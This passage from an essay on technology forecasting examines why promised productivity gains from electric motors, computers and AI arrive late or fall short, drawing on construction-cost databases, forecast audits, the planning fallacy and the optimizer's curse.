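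Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system the motors had to replace. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

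At first, owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, a system called unit drive, and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and extend a building without rehanging the shafts.

The sellers' forecasts missed most of this gain. The sellers promised to cut coal bills by 20% to 60%, but fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 60% cut would have saved less than 2% of that cost. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker collected reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. Satisfied customers may have been the most likely to report, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the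 coal savings.

Several things slowed the change. Few owners would scrap shafts and engines that still worked, so unit drive suited new factories best. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Cheap power from utilities was also slow to arrive, and in 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. One Maine shoe factory was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

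The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with David's for the earliest motors.

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

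Output per hour rose by 87% in the forty years to 1919 and by another 72% in the next ten. David found that the surge in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of motors attached to individual machines, known as unit drive. This is good evidence that unit drive contributed to the surge, but not proof, because nobody counted how many factories had adopted it and other changes, such as the moving assembly line, were spreading at the same time.

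### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

David argued that it was too early to look for the gains from computers. In 1990, computers provided about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, compared with the 11% of factory power that electric motors provided in 1904. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to total factor productivity growth only after it has replaced half of the old equipment, even though it is likely to spread fastest in the early years.

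One simpler explanation is that computers and software were a small part of the economy's capital. Daniel Sichel calculated that they could therefore add only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth. Statisticians may also have missed some output, especially in services, but David reports that even under extreme assumptions, the growing weight of badly measured industries explained only 12% of the slowdown.

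The speed-up came in the mid-1990s, when growth in US output per hour roughly doubled to nearly 3% a year. Growth stayed high until about 2004, then fell back to about 1.3% over the next decade. In a slide presentation, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, most of them rich.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, saw the gain as narrow and brief. He argued in 2000 that the faster growth came almost entirely from making computers and other durable goods, which made up about an eighth of the private economy. The timing of the speed-up fits David's account, but its end does not fit well, because companies were still adding computers when growth fell.

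### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers a reason why official statistics could understate a gain at first and exaggerate it later. A general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, needs a great deal of complementary investment, much of which the national accounts never record as investment.

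1. A company buys new software and moves some of its staff from serving customers to training, cleaning up data and redesigning work. Statisticians count the hours but not the result, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity is too low.
2. The trained staff and new procedures start to raise sales. Statisticians count the extra sales but not the hidden asset that helped to produce them. Measured productivity growth is too high.
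3. Eventually the company's hidden spending and its hidden assets grow at about the same rate, and the two errors nearly cancel.

The correction, rearranged from their equation, is

T = M + (i × u) − (k × v)

where T is true TFP growth and M is measured TFP growth. Unrecorded investment is a share i of output and grows at rate u. The unrecorded assets that companies already have earn a share k of output and grow at rate v. The next table uses invented numbers and holds true growth at 1.5% a year throughout.

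| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded investment, share of output (i) | 2.5% | 5% |
| Its growth (u) | 50% | 0% |
| Earnings of unrecorded assets, share of output (k) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth of those assets (v) | 60% | 20% |
| Correction (i × u − k × v) | +0.83 points | −0.70 points |
| Measured TFP growth (M) | 0.67% | 2.20% |

An observer would see productivity growth more than triple and might credit a breakthrough, though true growth had not changed.

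Nobody records hidden assets or the investment in them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the assets from share prices. If investors value companies at much more than their recorded assets, part of the excess probably reflects trained staff and better procedures. Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software.

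That extra gap adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004, when growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points, so hidden investment explains at most a small part of the slowdown. The correction may also be too large, because a high share price can reflect market power or optimism as well as useful assets.

### Early losses in American manufacturing

The J-curve originally described an error in the statistics, but *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers using AI also suffered real losses at first. The study used a compulsory Census Bureau survey for 2021 that covered about 28,500 plants, 22.8% of which used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracked the survivors'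 growth to 2021. The surveys predate the generative AI boom, so the AI was mostly used for jobs such as inspecting products and scheduling production.

McElheran and colleagues measured plants' AI use on an index. In 2021, plants one standard deviation higher on the index, a typical difference between plants, had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for size, management and other technology. Within the same firm, a rise of one standard deviation between 2012 and 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

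A third method gave a loss of about 44% by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The second group used about 0.08 standard deviations more AI and had roughly 5% lower TFP. If AI use explains the whole TFP difference, the ratio of the two differences implies the 44% loss.

That estimate applies only to plants whose choice depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The method also multiplies any other difference between the groups by about twelve, so if something unrelated to AI had changed one group's productivity by 1%, the estimated 44% loss would become roughly 37% or 51%. The smaller losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical plant.

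The losses seem to come from disruption. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. Many had dropped management practices such as having ordinary workers review performance figures, which explains about half of their loss. These practices resemble the Toyota methods that General Motors struggled to copy from NUMMI.

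Firms using AI by 2017 that survived to 2021 grew faster than other survivors in jobs, sales and output per worker. Young firms did best. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity over the four years. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less at the start than those competing on cost.

The recovery is less certain than the loss. The growth figures leave out firms that closed, and stronger firms may have adopted AI earlier. The surveys also don't record the year of adoption, so they can't show when, or whether, the average adopter recovered what it had lost.

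### What a delay costs

Even a gain that is certain to arrive is worth less if it arrives late. Suppose a technology will bring in 100 a year forever and the discount rate is 5%. If the gain starts next year, its present value is 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000. If it starts ten years later, its present value is 2,000 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 1,228. A forecast that got the size of the gain right but missed the ten-year delay would overstate its present value by 63%.

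The costs usually come on schedule, even when the gains are late. A buyer who pays 1,500 at the start expects to be 500 better off but ends up 272 worse off. The table shows how much of the promised value remains after different delays.

| Delay | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 78% | 71% |
| 10 years | 74% | 61% | 51% |
| 20 years | 55% | 38% | 26% |
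| 40 years | 31% | 14% | 7% |

These figures assume that the gain lasts forever. If something better will replace the technology in twenty years regardless, a ten-year delay removes the first ten years of gains and adds none at the end. At a 5% discount rate, the value falls from 1,246 to 474, or 38% of the original. MYCIN's rules would have faced this problem, because new antibiotics made them obsolete within about five years.

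A gain that arrives ten years late can still make up for the wait, but at a 5% discount rate it has to be 63% larger than promised. The electric motor's gain was much larger than the coal savings its sellers had promised, but an owner who converted in 1890 and waited until the 1920s to reorganize the factory would have lost much of the advantage.

### Telling a delay from an absence

The claim that gains arrive late can excuse any shortfall. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt made a version of this objection in *Waiting for Godot*, their 1997 paper on computers, where they complained that "the long run" was too vague to be useful. The choice of examples also favors the claim, because people cite electricity, whose gains eventually arrived, and not Watson for Oncology or the older mammography software.

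David accepted much of this. The history of the electric motor showed that it was too soon in 1990 to dismiss computers. But David warned that this history was no basis for predicting when a surge would come, and no guarantee that one would. Some investment goes into methods that companies later abandon.

The lag explanation makes claims that people can check before the gains arrive. If companies are in the early part of a J-curve, they must be spending more on training, data and redesigned work, because without that spending there is no hidden asset to produce gains later. Executives surveyed near the end of 2025 reported larger gains from AI than appeared in their revenue. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) suggests a delay, though most of the spending was on subscriptions and other running costs. Even heavy spending may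 not bring early gains, as General Motors found when it automated.

Better evidence would be early adopters pulling ahead of similar companies that waited, with failed adopters included in the comparison. The gains should also be concentrated where companies reorganized. Factory owners saved some coal by attaching an electric motor to the old shafts, but they got more output by rearranging the machines. If companies that have spent several years reorganizing do no better than companies that have only bought the product, there is probably no gain.

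By these tests, the expert systems that Gill traced looked poor by 1992, because companies had stopped using most of them and were losing the people who developed them. The history of the electric motor alone would not have given a manager enough reason to keep waiting for the promised savings.

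## How common overestimation is

A manager would learn more from a large set of forecasts paired with their outcomes than from the history of the electric motor. Nobody has compiled such a set for automation, but two researchers have compiled one for public construction.

### Public investment projects

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) gathered data on 2,062 public investment projects of eight types, in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual cost by the estimate at the time officials decided to build it. Where they could, they did the same for benefits, usually by counting passengers, vehicles or other users in the first year, so their benefit figures are realization ratios for early use.

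The last column of the table combines the two errors to show how much planners overstated a project's benefit-cost ratio if both averages apply. This ratio is the project's benefits divided by its costs.

| Type | Projects with benefit data | Actual cost ÷ forecast cost | Realization ratio for benefits | Overstatement of the benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 236% |
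| Dams | 84 | 1.96 | 0.89 | 120% |
| Rail | 74 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 1.36 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Power plants | 23 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Bridges | 26 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Buildings | 20 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Roads | 532 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 29% |

At these averages, a railway that planners expected to return $2 for every $1 spent would have returned 94 cents. Flyvbjerg and Bester summarize the overstatement as 50% to 200%, but their averages span a wider range, and half of the project types fall below 50%.

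A forecast can be wrong without being biased, so the researchers also used the Wilcoxon test to check whether the misses balanced. The test ranks misses by size and compares the totals for overestimates and underestimates, which should be similar if planners are equally likely to err in either direction. Planners underestimated costs for all eight project types, by more than chance would explain. They also clearly overestimated benefits for dams, rail, roads and tunnels. Chance could explain the small benefit shortfalls for bridges, buildings and power plants, and the four bus projects were too few to test. On average, planners did not underestimate benefits for any type, and their forecasts got no better over the 86 years.

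Benefits came much closer to the forecasts than costs did. Two-thirds of the projects with benefit data were roads, which delivered 96% of their forecast benefits. The other 254 projects delivered about 83%.

Some projects did far better than planners expected. Denmark's Great Belt bridge exceeded its forecast costs by 45%, but it exceeded its forecast benefits by 90%. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that underestimated benefits often rescue projects whose costs were also underestimated. That did not happen in about 80% of projects, and Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the gains from the successful projects did not make up for the losses from the others.

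### What the construction data can't settle

Flyvbjerg and Bester concluded that cost-benefit analysis, as planners practice it, is "worse than worthless". Valila (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepted that the forecasting errors are large and systematic but rejected that conclusion.

One problem is that benefits are measured by first-year use, which can stand for lifetime benefit only if later years miss the forecast by the same proportion. This measure also leaves out running costs and effects on people who never use the project. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that slow starters rarely catch up. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel carried 45% of the passengers forecast for its first year, and it still had not reached the forecast after 20 years. But Flyvbjerg and Bester have later figures for few projects, and a first-year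 measure would have missed most of what factories gained from electric motors.

Valila also objects that a forecasting error doesn't show whether a project was worth building. Suppose planners expect a road to return $4 for every $1 spent, and overstate the ratio by 29%. The road still returns about $3.10. Valila simulated 1,000 projects with the average errors in the database, lives of 25 years, and first-year benefits that planners expected to be 10% to 50% of the construction cost. Benefits exceeded costs in 87.5% of cases, or 51% with the average errors for bus rapid transit. These shares depend on the assumed range of benefits, and the simulation leaves out upkeep, so they don't prove that most projects were worthwhile. They do show that the size of the errors isn't enough to determine whether the projects were worth building. Outsiders can't check the records because the database is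 not open.

The database sample also contains no software, but the construction data may hint at how far its results apply to automation. Drivers can use a new road or bridge without changing their habits, while railways and bus lines, which had the largest benefit shortfalls, need people to travel differently. Most automation is closer to a railway, since staff have to work differently before it brings benefits. This is a guess from eight averages, and tunnels don't fit it well.

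The other feature is a limit on how far benefits can exceed the forecast. A bridge can carry only so many cars, so its benefits will never be ten times the forecast, but a program can reach a hundred times as many users as its makers expected at little extra cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester's finding that projects that beat their forecasts don't make up for those that fall short may therefore not hold for software.

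### Audits of technology forecasts

Other studies have compared technology forecasts with what happened. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) covers Americans' predictions from those years. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) uses a panel to grade 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) checks predictions from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports an audit of nonfiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

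| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made 33 years ahead | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges, where 1 is best and 5 worst | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, made at least 10 years ahead | Event came within 30% of the forecast period (7 to 13 years for a 10-year forecast) | 35% |
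| Karnofsky | 389, made at least 30 years ahead | Graders called it correct; ambiguous ones left out | 44% |

The rates look alike, but they depend heavily on the scoring rules. If the 69 ambiguous predictions in Karnofsky's audit counted as failures, the rate would fall from 44% to 37%. The programmer Dan Luu scored a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as 7% accurate, while an admirer had scored the same list at 86%. Luu scored most of the other well-known futurists who had made enough checkable predictions at 10% or less.

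A low hit rate shows overestimation only if the forecaster expected a higher one. A forecaster who gives ten bold ideas a 40% chance each, and sees four come true, has judged the odds well. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of their 100 forecasts. They also gave a separate list of "less likely" ones, with odds as high as 83%, so they must have rated the main 100 higher still. About half as many of the 100 came true as they seem to have expected.

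The audits disagree about whether forecasters tend to be early or late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that predictions were as likely to be too early as too late, and Mullins found the same. But Mullins's test of timing covers 236 forecasts and omits 187 whose events had not occurred and so had no date to check. Some of those were forecasts of quantities such as population, which can miss in either direction. But the test also leaves out the most optimistic error possible, predicting a machine that never appears. Mullins also dropped 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 were clearly too early. About as many were right as wrong for 2009, but for 2019 the wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one.

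Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80% of forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

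Forecasters are also better at predicting what a technology will do than what will follow from it. Wise found predictions of technology's effects significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. The three science-fiction writers were right 51% of the time about what technology would be capable of and 35% of the time about how it would interact with the economy or culture, and all three were more accurate about capabilities. In Mullins's audit, forecasts of the economy did worst, at 19%, compared with 37% for technology.

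### Technologies that beat their forecasts

The best-known forecast that proved too low was about mobile phones. In the early 1980s, as the story is usually told, the consultancy McKinsey advised AT&T that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile subscribers in 2000. It had about 109 million, some 120 times as many. The forecasters were thinking of heavy, expensive phones, but phones became much lighter and cheaper.

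Solar power also grew faster than projected. In its main scenario, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* for 2010 projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had about 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024, or 12 times the projection. Growing production made panels cheaper, which brought in more buyers, as in the Japanese model of robot sales.

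A few successes on this scale can push the total gain above the total forecast even if most forecasts are too high. Suppose ten technologies have the same promised gain, and nine deliver 30% of it while one delivers 12 times the promised gain. Together, the ten deliver 1.47 times what their makers promised. Most benefit forecasts can therefore be too high even when people don't overestimate the benefits of new technology as a whole. For a single decision, it matters more that most forecasts are too high, unless the buyer has some way to recognize the exceptional technology in advance.

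### Overestimated costs and harms

Forecasters also overestimate costs, at least when others bear them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only 3.

Their explanation weakens the case for a simple bias against regulation. Agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, or per workplace made safer, about as often as they underestimated it. The agencies mainly overestimated how much change the rules would cause. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, but only 60 need one. The total cost is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the agency had the filter's price right, and the rule removes only 60% of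 the expected pollution. Harrington and colleagues therefore suspected that the agencies had overestimated the benefits as well.

Forecasters also overestimated how many jobs robots would destroy and create. In 2013, as machine learning advanced, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne) estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations whose work computers could take over, perhaps within a decade or two. It did not predict how many jobs would disappear, and American employers had about 22 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. Anyone who discounts promised benefits because companies adopt technology slowly should also discount harms that depend on adoption. This argument does not apply to harms that a few users, or a single system, could cause.

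### AI capability

Early forecasts of AI progress were far too high. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Several recent forecasts, however, have been too low.

The clearest evidence comes from contests in which people predicted scores on specific tests before the results existed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt reported that progress was faster than the forecasters expected on three and slower on one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, and "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests, when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two companies' systems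 reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |

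FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a more recent example. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch later added an even harder tier. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026.

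Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before that, even the member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Such a revision shows only that forecasters think their earlier dates were too late, and the new dates can also be wrong.

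Most of these forecasts are about capability, or what a system can do on a test, rather than the gain from using it. The two can differ, as they did with the second Epic sepsis model and Hinton's forecast about radiologists. So forecasts of AI's capability can be too low while forecasts of its benefits are too high, and Wise's finding about effects suggests that the errors will differ in size.

Faster progress on capability could still bring gains sooner, because a system that can't do a task brings no benefit from it. People who think advanced AI differs in kind from earlier automation add that a sufficiently capable system could do much of the complementary work itself, such as cleaning up data, connecting old software and checking results. If they are right, the gap between capability and benefit should shrink as the systems improve. The benchmark scores can't show whether they are right,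 because on a benchmark someone has already prepared the problem and specified how to mark the answer.

### A fair sample

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for judging how common overestimation is. Forecasts for Watson for Oncology and Ford's driverless taxis were too high, while those for mobile phones and solar panels were too low. Even a list of forecasts compiled before the outcome is known needs careful reading. The forecasts of American robots that the Hunts collected all proved too high, but most extended the same recent growth rates, so they are not independent tests.

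Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that the construction database contains only approved projects. Officials are more likely to approve projects with overestimated benefits, so forecasts for rejected projects might have been less biased. The approved projects are still the right comparison for a manager whose proposal has already beaten its rivals, because that proposal went through the same kind of selection.

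Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that employed Muehlhauser and commissioned Mullins's audit, explained in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* why so little can be learned from such audits. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, few state how confident the forecaster was, and there is seldom a simple rival forecast to compare them with. Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts. Open Philanthropy recommends recording forecasts now and waiting to see how they turn out instead.

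For benefits of automation, a useful register would take every forecast from a source fixed in advance, such as all the savings that government agencies claim when they ask for money to buy software in a given year. Each entry would give:

- the quantity, the date and the forecaster's confidence;
- a simple rival forecast, such as the current trend continued;
- the capability the forecaster expects, separately from the gain.

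Someone with no stake in the result would then measure the outcome after one, five, ten and twenty years and compare it with that of similar offices that did not buy the automation. Repeating the measurement would show whether gains came late or never came. Abandoned projects would count as zero or negative gains.

If 60% of forecasts are too high and 40% too low, the register would need only about 200 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the average gain relative to forecast is much harder. Suppose one technology in 50 delivers 12 times its forecast gain and the rest deliver half. The true average is then 0.73 times the forecast, but a sample of 200 would usually contain between one and eight of the big successes, so its average could fall anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.96. A register opened in 2027 would have its first ten-year results in 2037.

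## Why benefit forecasts run high

A register of forecasts and outcomes would show how far promised gains exceed realized ones, but not why, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy. Forecasters may be too hopeful about their own projects, or they may inflate the numbers to win approval. Even if every forecast is honest and unbiased, buyers may be disappointed because they choose the highest one.

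### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better than similar past projects did, even when one knows how those projects went. They contrasted the inside view, in which a forecaster starts from the plan and imagines carrying out each step, with the outside view, in which the forecaster starts from the results of similar projects. A hospital takes the inside view when it pictures nurses responding to each sepsis alert, and the outside view when it starts from how often clinicians overrode earlier kinds of alert.

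The inside view tends to be optimistic because a plan describes how the project succeeds and leaves out most of the problems that could arise, since each is unlikely. But if 20 independent problems each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honors thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they predicted, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as possible. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did.

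In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past assignments. Students who first described how late they usually finished were still too optimistic about a new task. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out what those habits implied for the new task. Their predictions were still off by as many days as before, but the errors were now split equally between too early and too late.

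These experiments measured completion dates, so they apply most directly to gains that arrive late. Extending them to the size of gains is a reasonable extrapolation, because managers planning the savings from new software also tend to imagine staff using it as intended.

If the planning fallacy is the cause, people with no part in the project should be less optimistic. Buehler and colleagues gave outsiders the students' predictions along with their plans, their past records or both. The students had predicted that an assignment would take 5.5 days, the outsiders predicted 8.5, and it took 6.8. But in a trial of AI coding tools that Lobentanzer reviews, outside economists and machine-learning experts expected larger gains than the developers who did the work expected, so the planning fallacy can't be the whole explanation there.

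### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately overstating benefits or understating costs to win approval or funding. Many people gain from a high forecast. Founders use it to raise money, vendors to sell products, and officials to get a project into the budget. Researchers who promise more may win larger grants, and consultants can sell a study of a booming market more easily than one of a dull market. The penalty for being wrong is usually small, because the money has been spent by the time anyone can check.

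Court records sometimes provide the proof of deliberate deception that a motive alone does not. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe executives who misled investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and pleaded guilty to fraud. In Canada, the judge who led an inquiry into the Muskrat Falls dam decided to report executives to the police over the dam's underestimated costs.

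Both of those cases concern costs and dates. The best-documented dispute over benefits comes from Australia, where Sydney's Lane Cove toll tunnel went bankrupt after drawing less than half the forecast traffic. In 2015, Australian courts decided the first cases over forecasts for public investments. Such lawsuits may allege carelessness rather than deceit, so the tunnel cases are weaker evidence of deceit than the guilty pleas. All these cases show that misrepresentation happens, but not how common it is.

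Dishonesty and honest optimism can produce the same forecast, so readers can't tell them apart from the numbers alone. Flyvbjerg and Bester tell of a chief executive who blamed the overrun on a high-speed railway on delays, difficult geology and rising prices. They replied that the planners had been optimistic about all three, unless somebody had misstated them on purpose, which would have led to the same overrun.

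Internal documents can show that a company privately expected less than it announced. Without them, one can compare forecasters who have something to sell with those who don't. This comparison gives a mixed answer for forecasts of the number of American robots in 1990. Joseph Engelberger, who sold robots, made the same forecast as a panel drawn mostly from companies that used them, and the robot makers' trade association expected fewer than either. All three forecasts were far too high, which suggests that many people with nothing to sell sincerely believed in the boom.

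### The optimizer's curse

Benefits can also fall short of forecasts when nobody is overly optimistic or dishonest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed why a buyer who picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates will be disappointed on average. An option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so errors that average out across all the options do not average out among the chosen ones.

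Suppose a certain kind of technology brings a company $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million, so about two-thirds of these technologies bring between $5 million and $15 million. Forecasts are right on average, but their errors also have a standard deviation of $5 million. A vendor forecasts that a new product of this kind will bring $20 million a year. How much should the company expect it to bring?

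Bayes' rule weighs each possible true gain by how common it is and how likely it would be to produce the forecast. A forecast of $20 million could come from a technology worth $20 million that the forecaster judged correctly, but such technologies are rare. It could also come from one worth $15 million that the forecaster overrated by $5 million. If gains and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of $5 million, the second case is about 2.7 times as likely as the first. An average technology, worth $10 million and overrated by $10 million, is as likely as one worth $20 million. The best estimate of the true gain is therefore $15 million.

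The general formula is

corrected estimate = m + w × (V − m), with w = 1 ÷ (1 + (e ÷ p)²)

where V is the forecast, m is the average gain from comparable technologies, p is the standard deviation of their true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. In the example e and p are equal, so w is one half and the company should believe half of the difference between 20 and 10. The table also shows what happens if the forecast errors are twice as large.

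| Forecast ($ million a year) | Corrected estimate, e = 5 | Corrected estimate, e = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 30 | 20 | 14 |

This correction lowers the forecast most for the most exciting technology of a decade. That forecast is furthest above the average, its errors are probably large because hardly anyone has used the technology yet, and the technology was singled out from many rivals. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that when a buyer chooses among three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The shortfall shrinks when one option is much better than the rest. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54,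 and if they are three apart, it is 0.07. These are corrected figures. Smith and Winkler's first paper understated the shortfall because an error in their simulation had put the 0.54 at 0.22.

Options with uncertain estimates also tend to rank highest. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate came from the poorly measured half 93% of the time. A donor who ignored that half and gave to the highest-rated charity in the other half would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A company that compares a proven machine with an untested one by promised savings may make the same mistake.

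Auctions show the effect with real money. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders in groups of six or seven lost money, but those in groups of three or four made a profit, which is consistent with more rivals making the winner's curse worse.

The usual way of evaluating machine-learning software can show gains that don't exist. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated software that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual evaluation still showed a gain in employment of about 60%, because the software had sent people wherever the model most overestimated their chances of finding work. Of 55 papers in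 a leading management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. The gains aren't necessarily zero in practice. A team that had published results for real refugees responded to the criticism with a sounder method and still found gains.

The optimizer's curse affects even a company that runs a randomized experiment and adopts the version with the best result, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains. But the company can check for the curse by testing every version again, including the ones it rejected. If the curse explains the overestimate, the winner will do worse the second time and the losers will tend to do better. If the forecasters were too optimistic or dishonest about all the versions, all of them will fall short of their forecasts.

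The weak point of the correction is the choice of comparable technologies. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which the assumed average was too low. As the true effects grew, the corrected estimates got worse and the uncorrected ones got better. Someone who thinks advanced AI differs in kind from earlier automation can accept the formula but reject the average. If AI belonged to a class of technologies worth $40 million a year on average, with the same spread and errors as before, the correction would raise the $20 million forecast to $30 million.

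That argument needs evidence other than the forecast itself, because a high forecast can't also be the reason to expect high gains. The bell curve may be wrong too. A few technologies, such as mobile phones, beat their forecasts by so much that a very high forecast deserves somewhat more trust than the formula gives it, but forecasters also make some enormous errors, which is a reason to trust it less.

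### The attention effect

People repeat striking forecasts more than cautious ones, so the recorded consensus can be higher than the one forecasters held.

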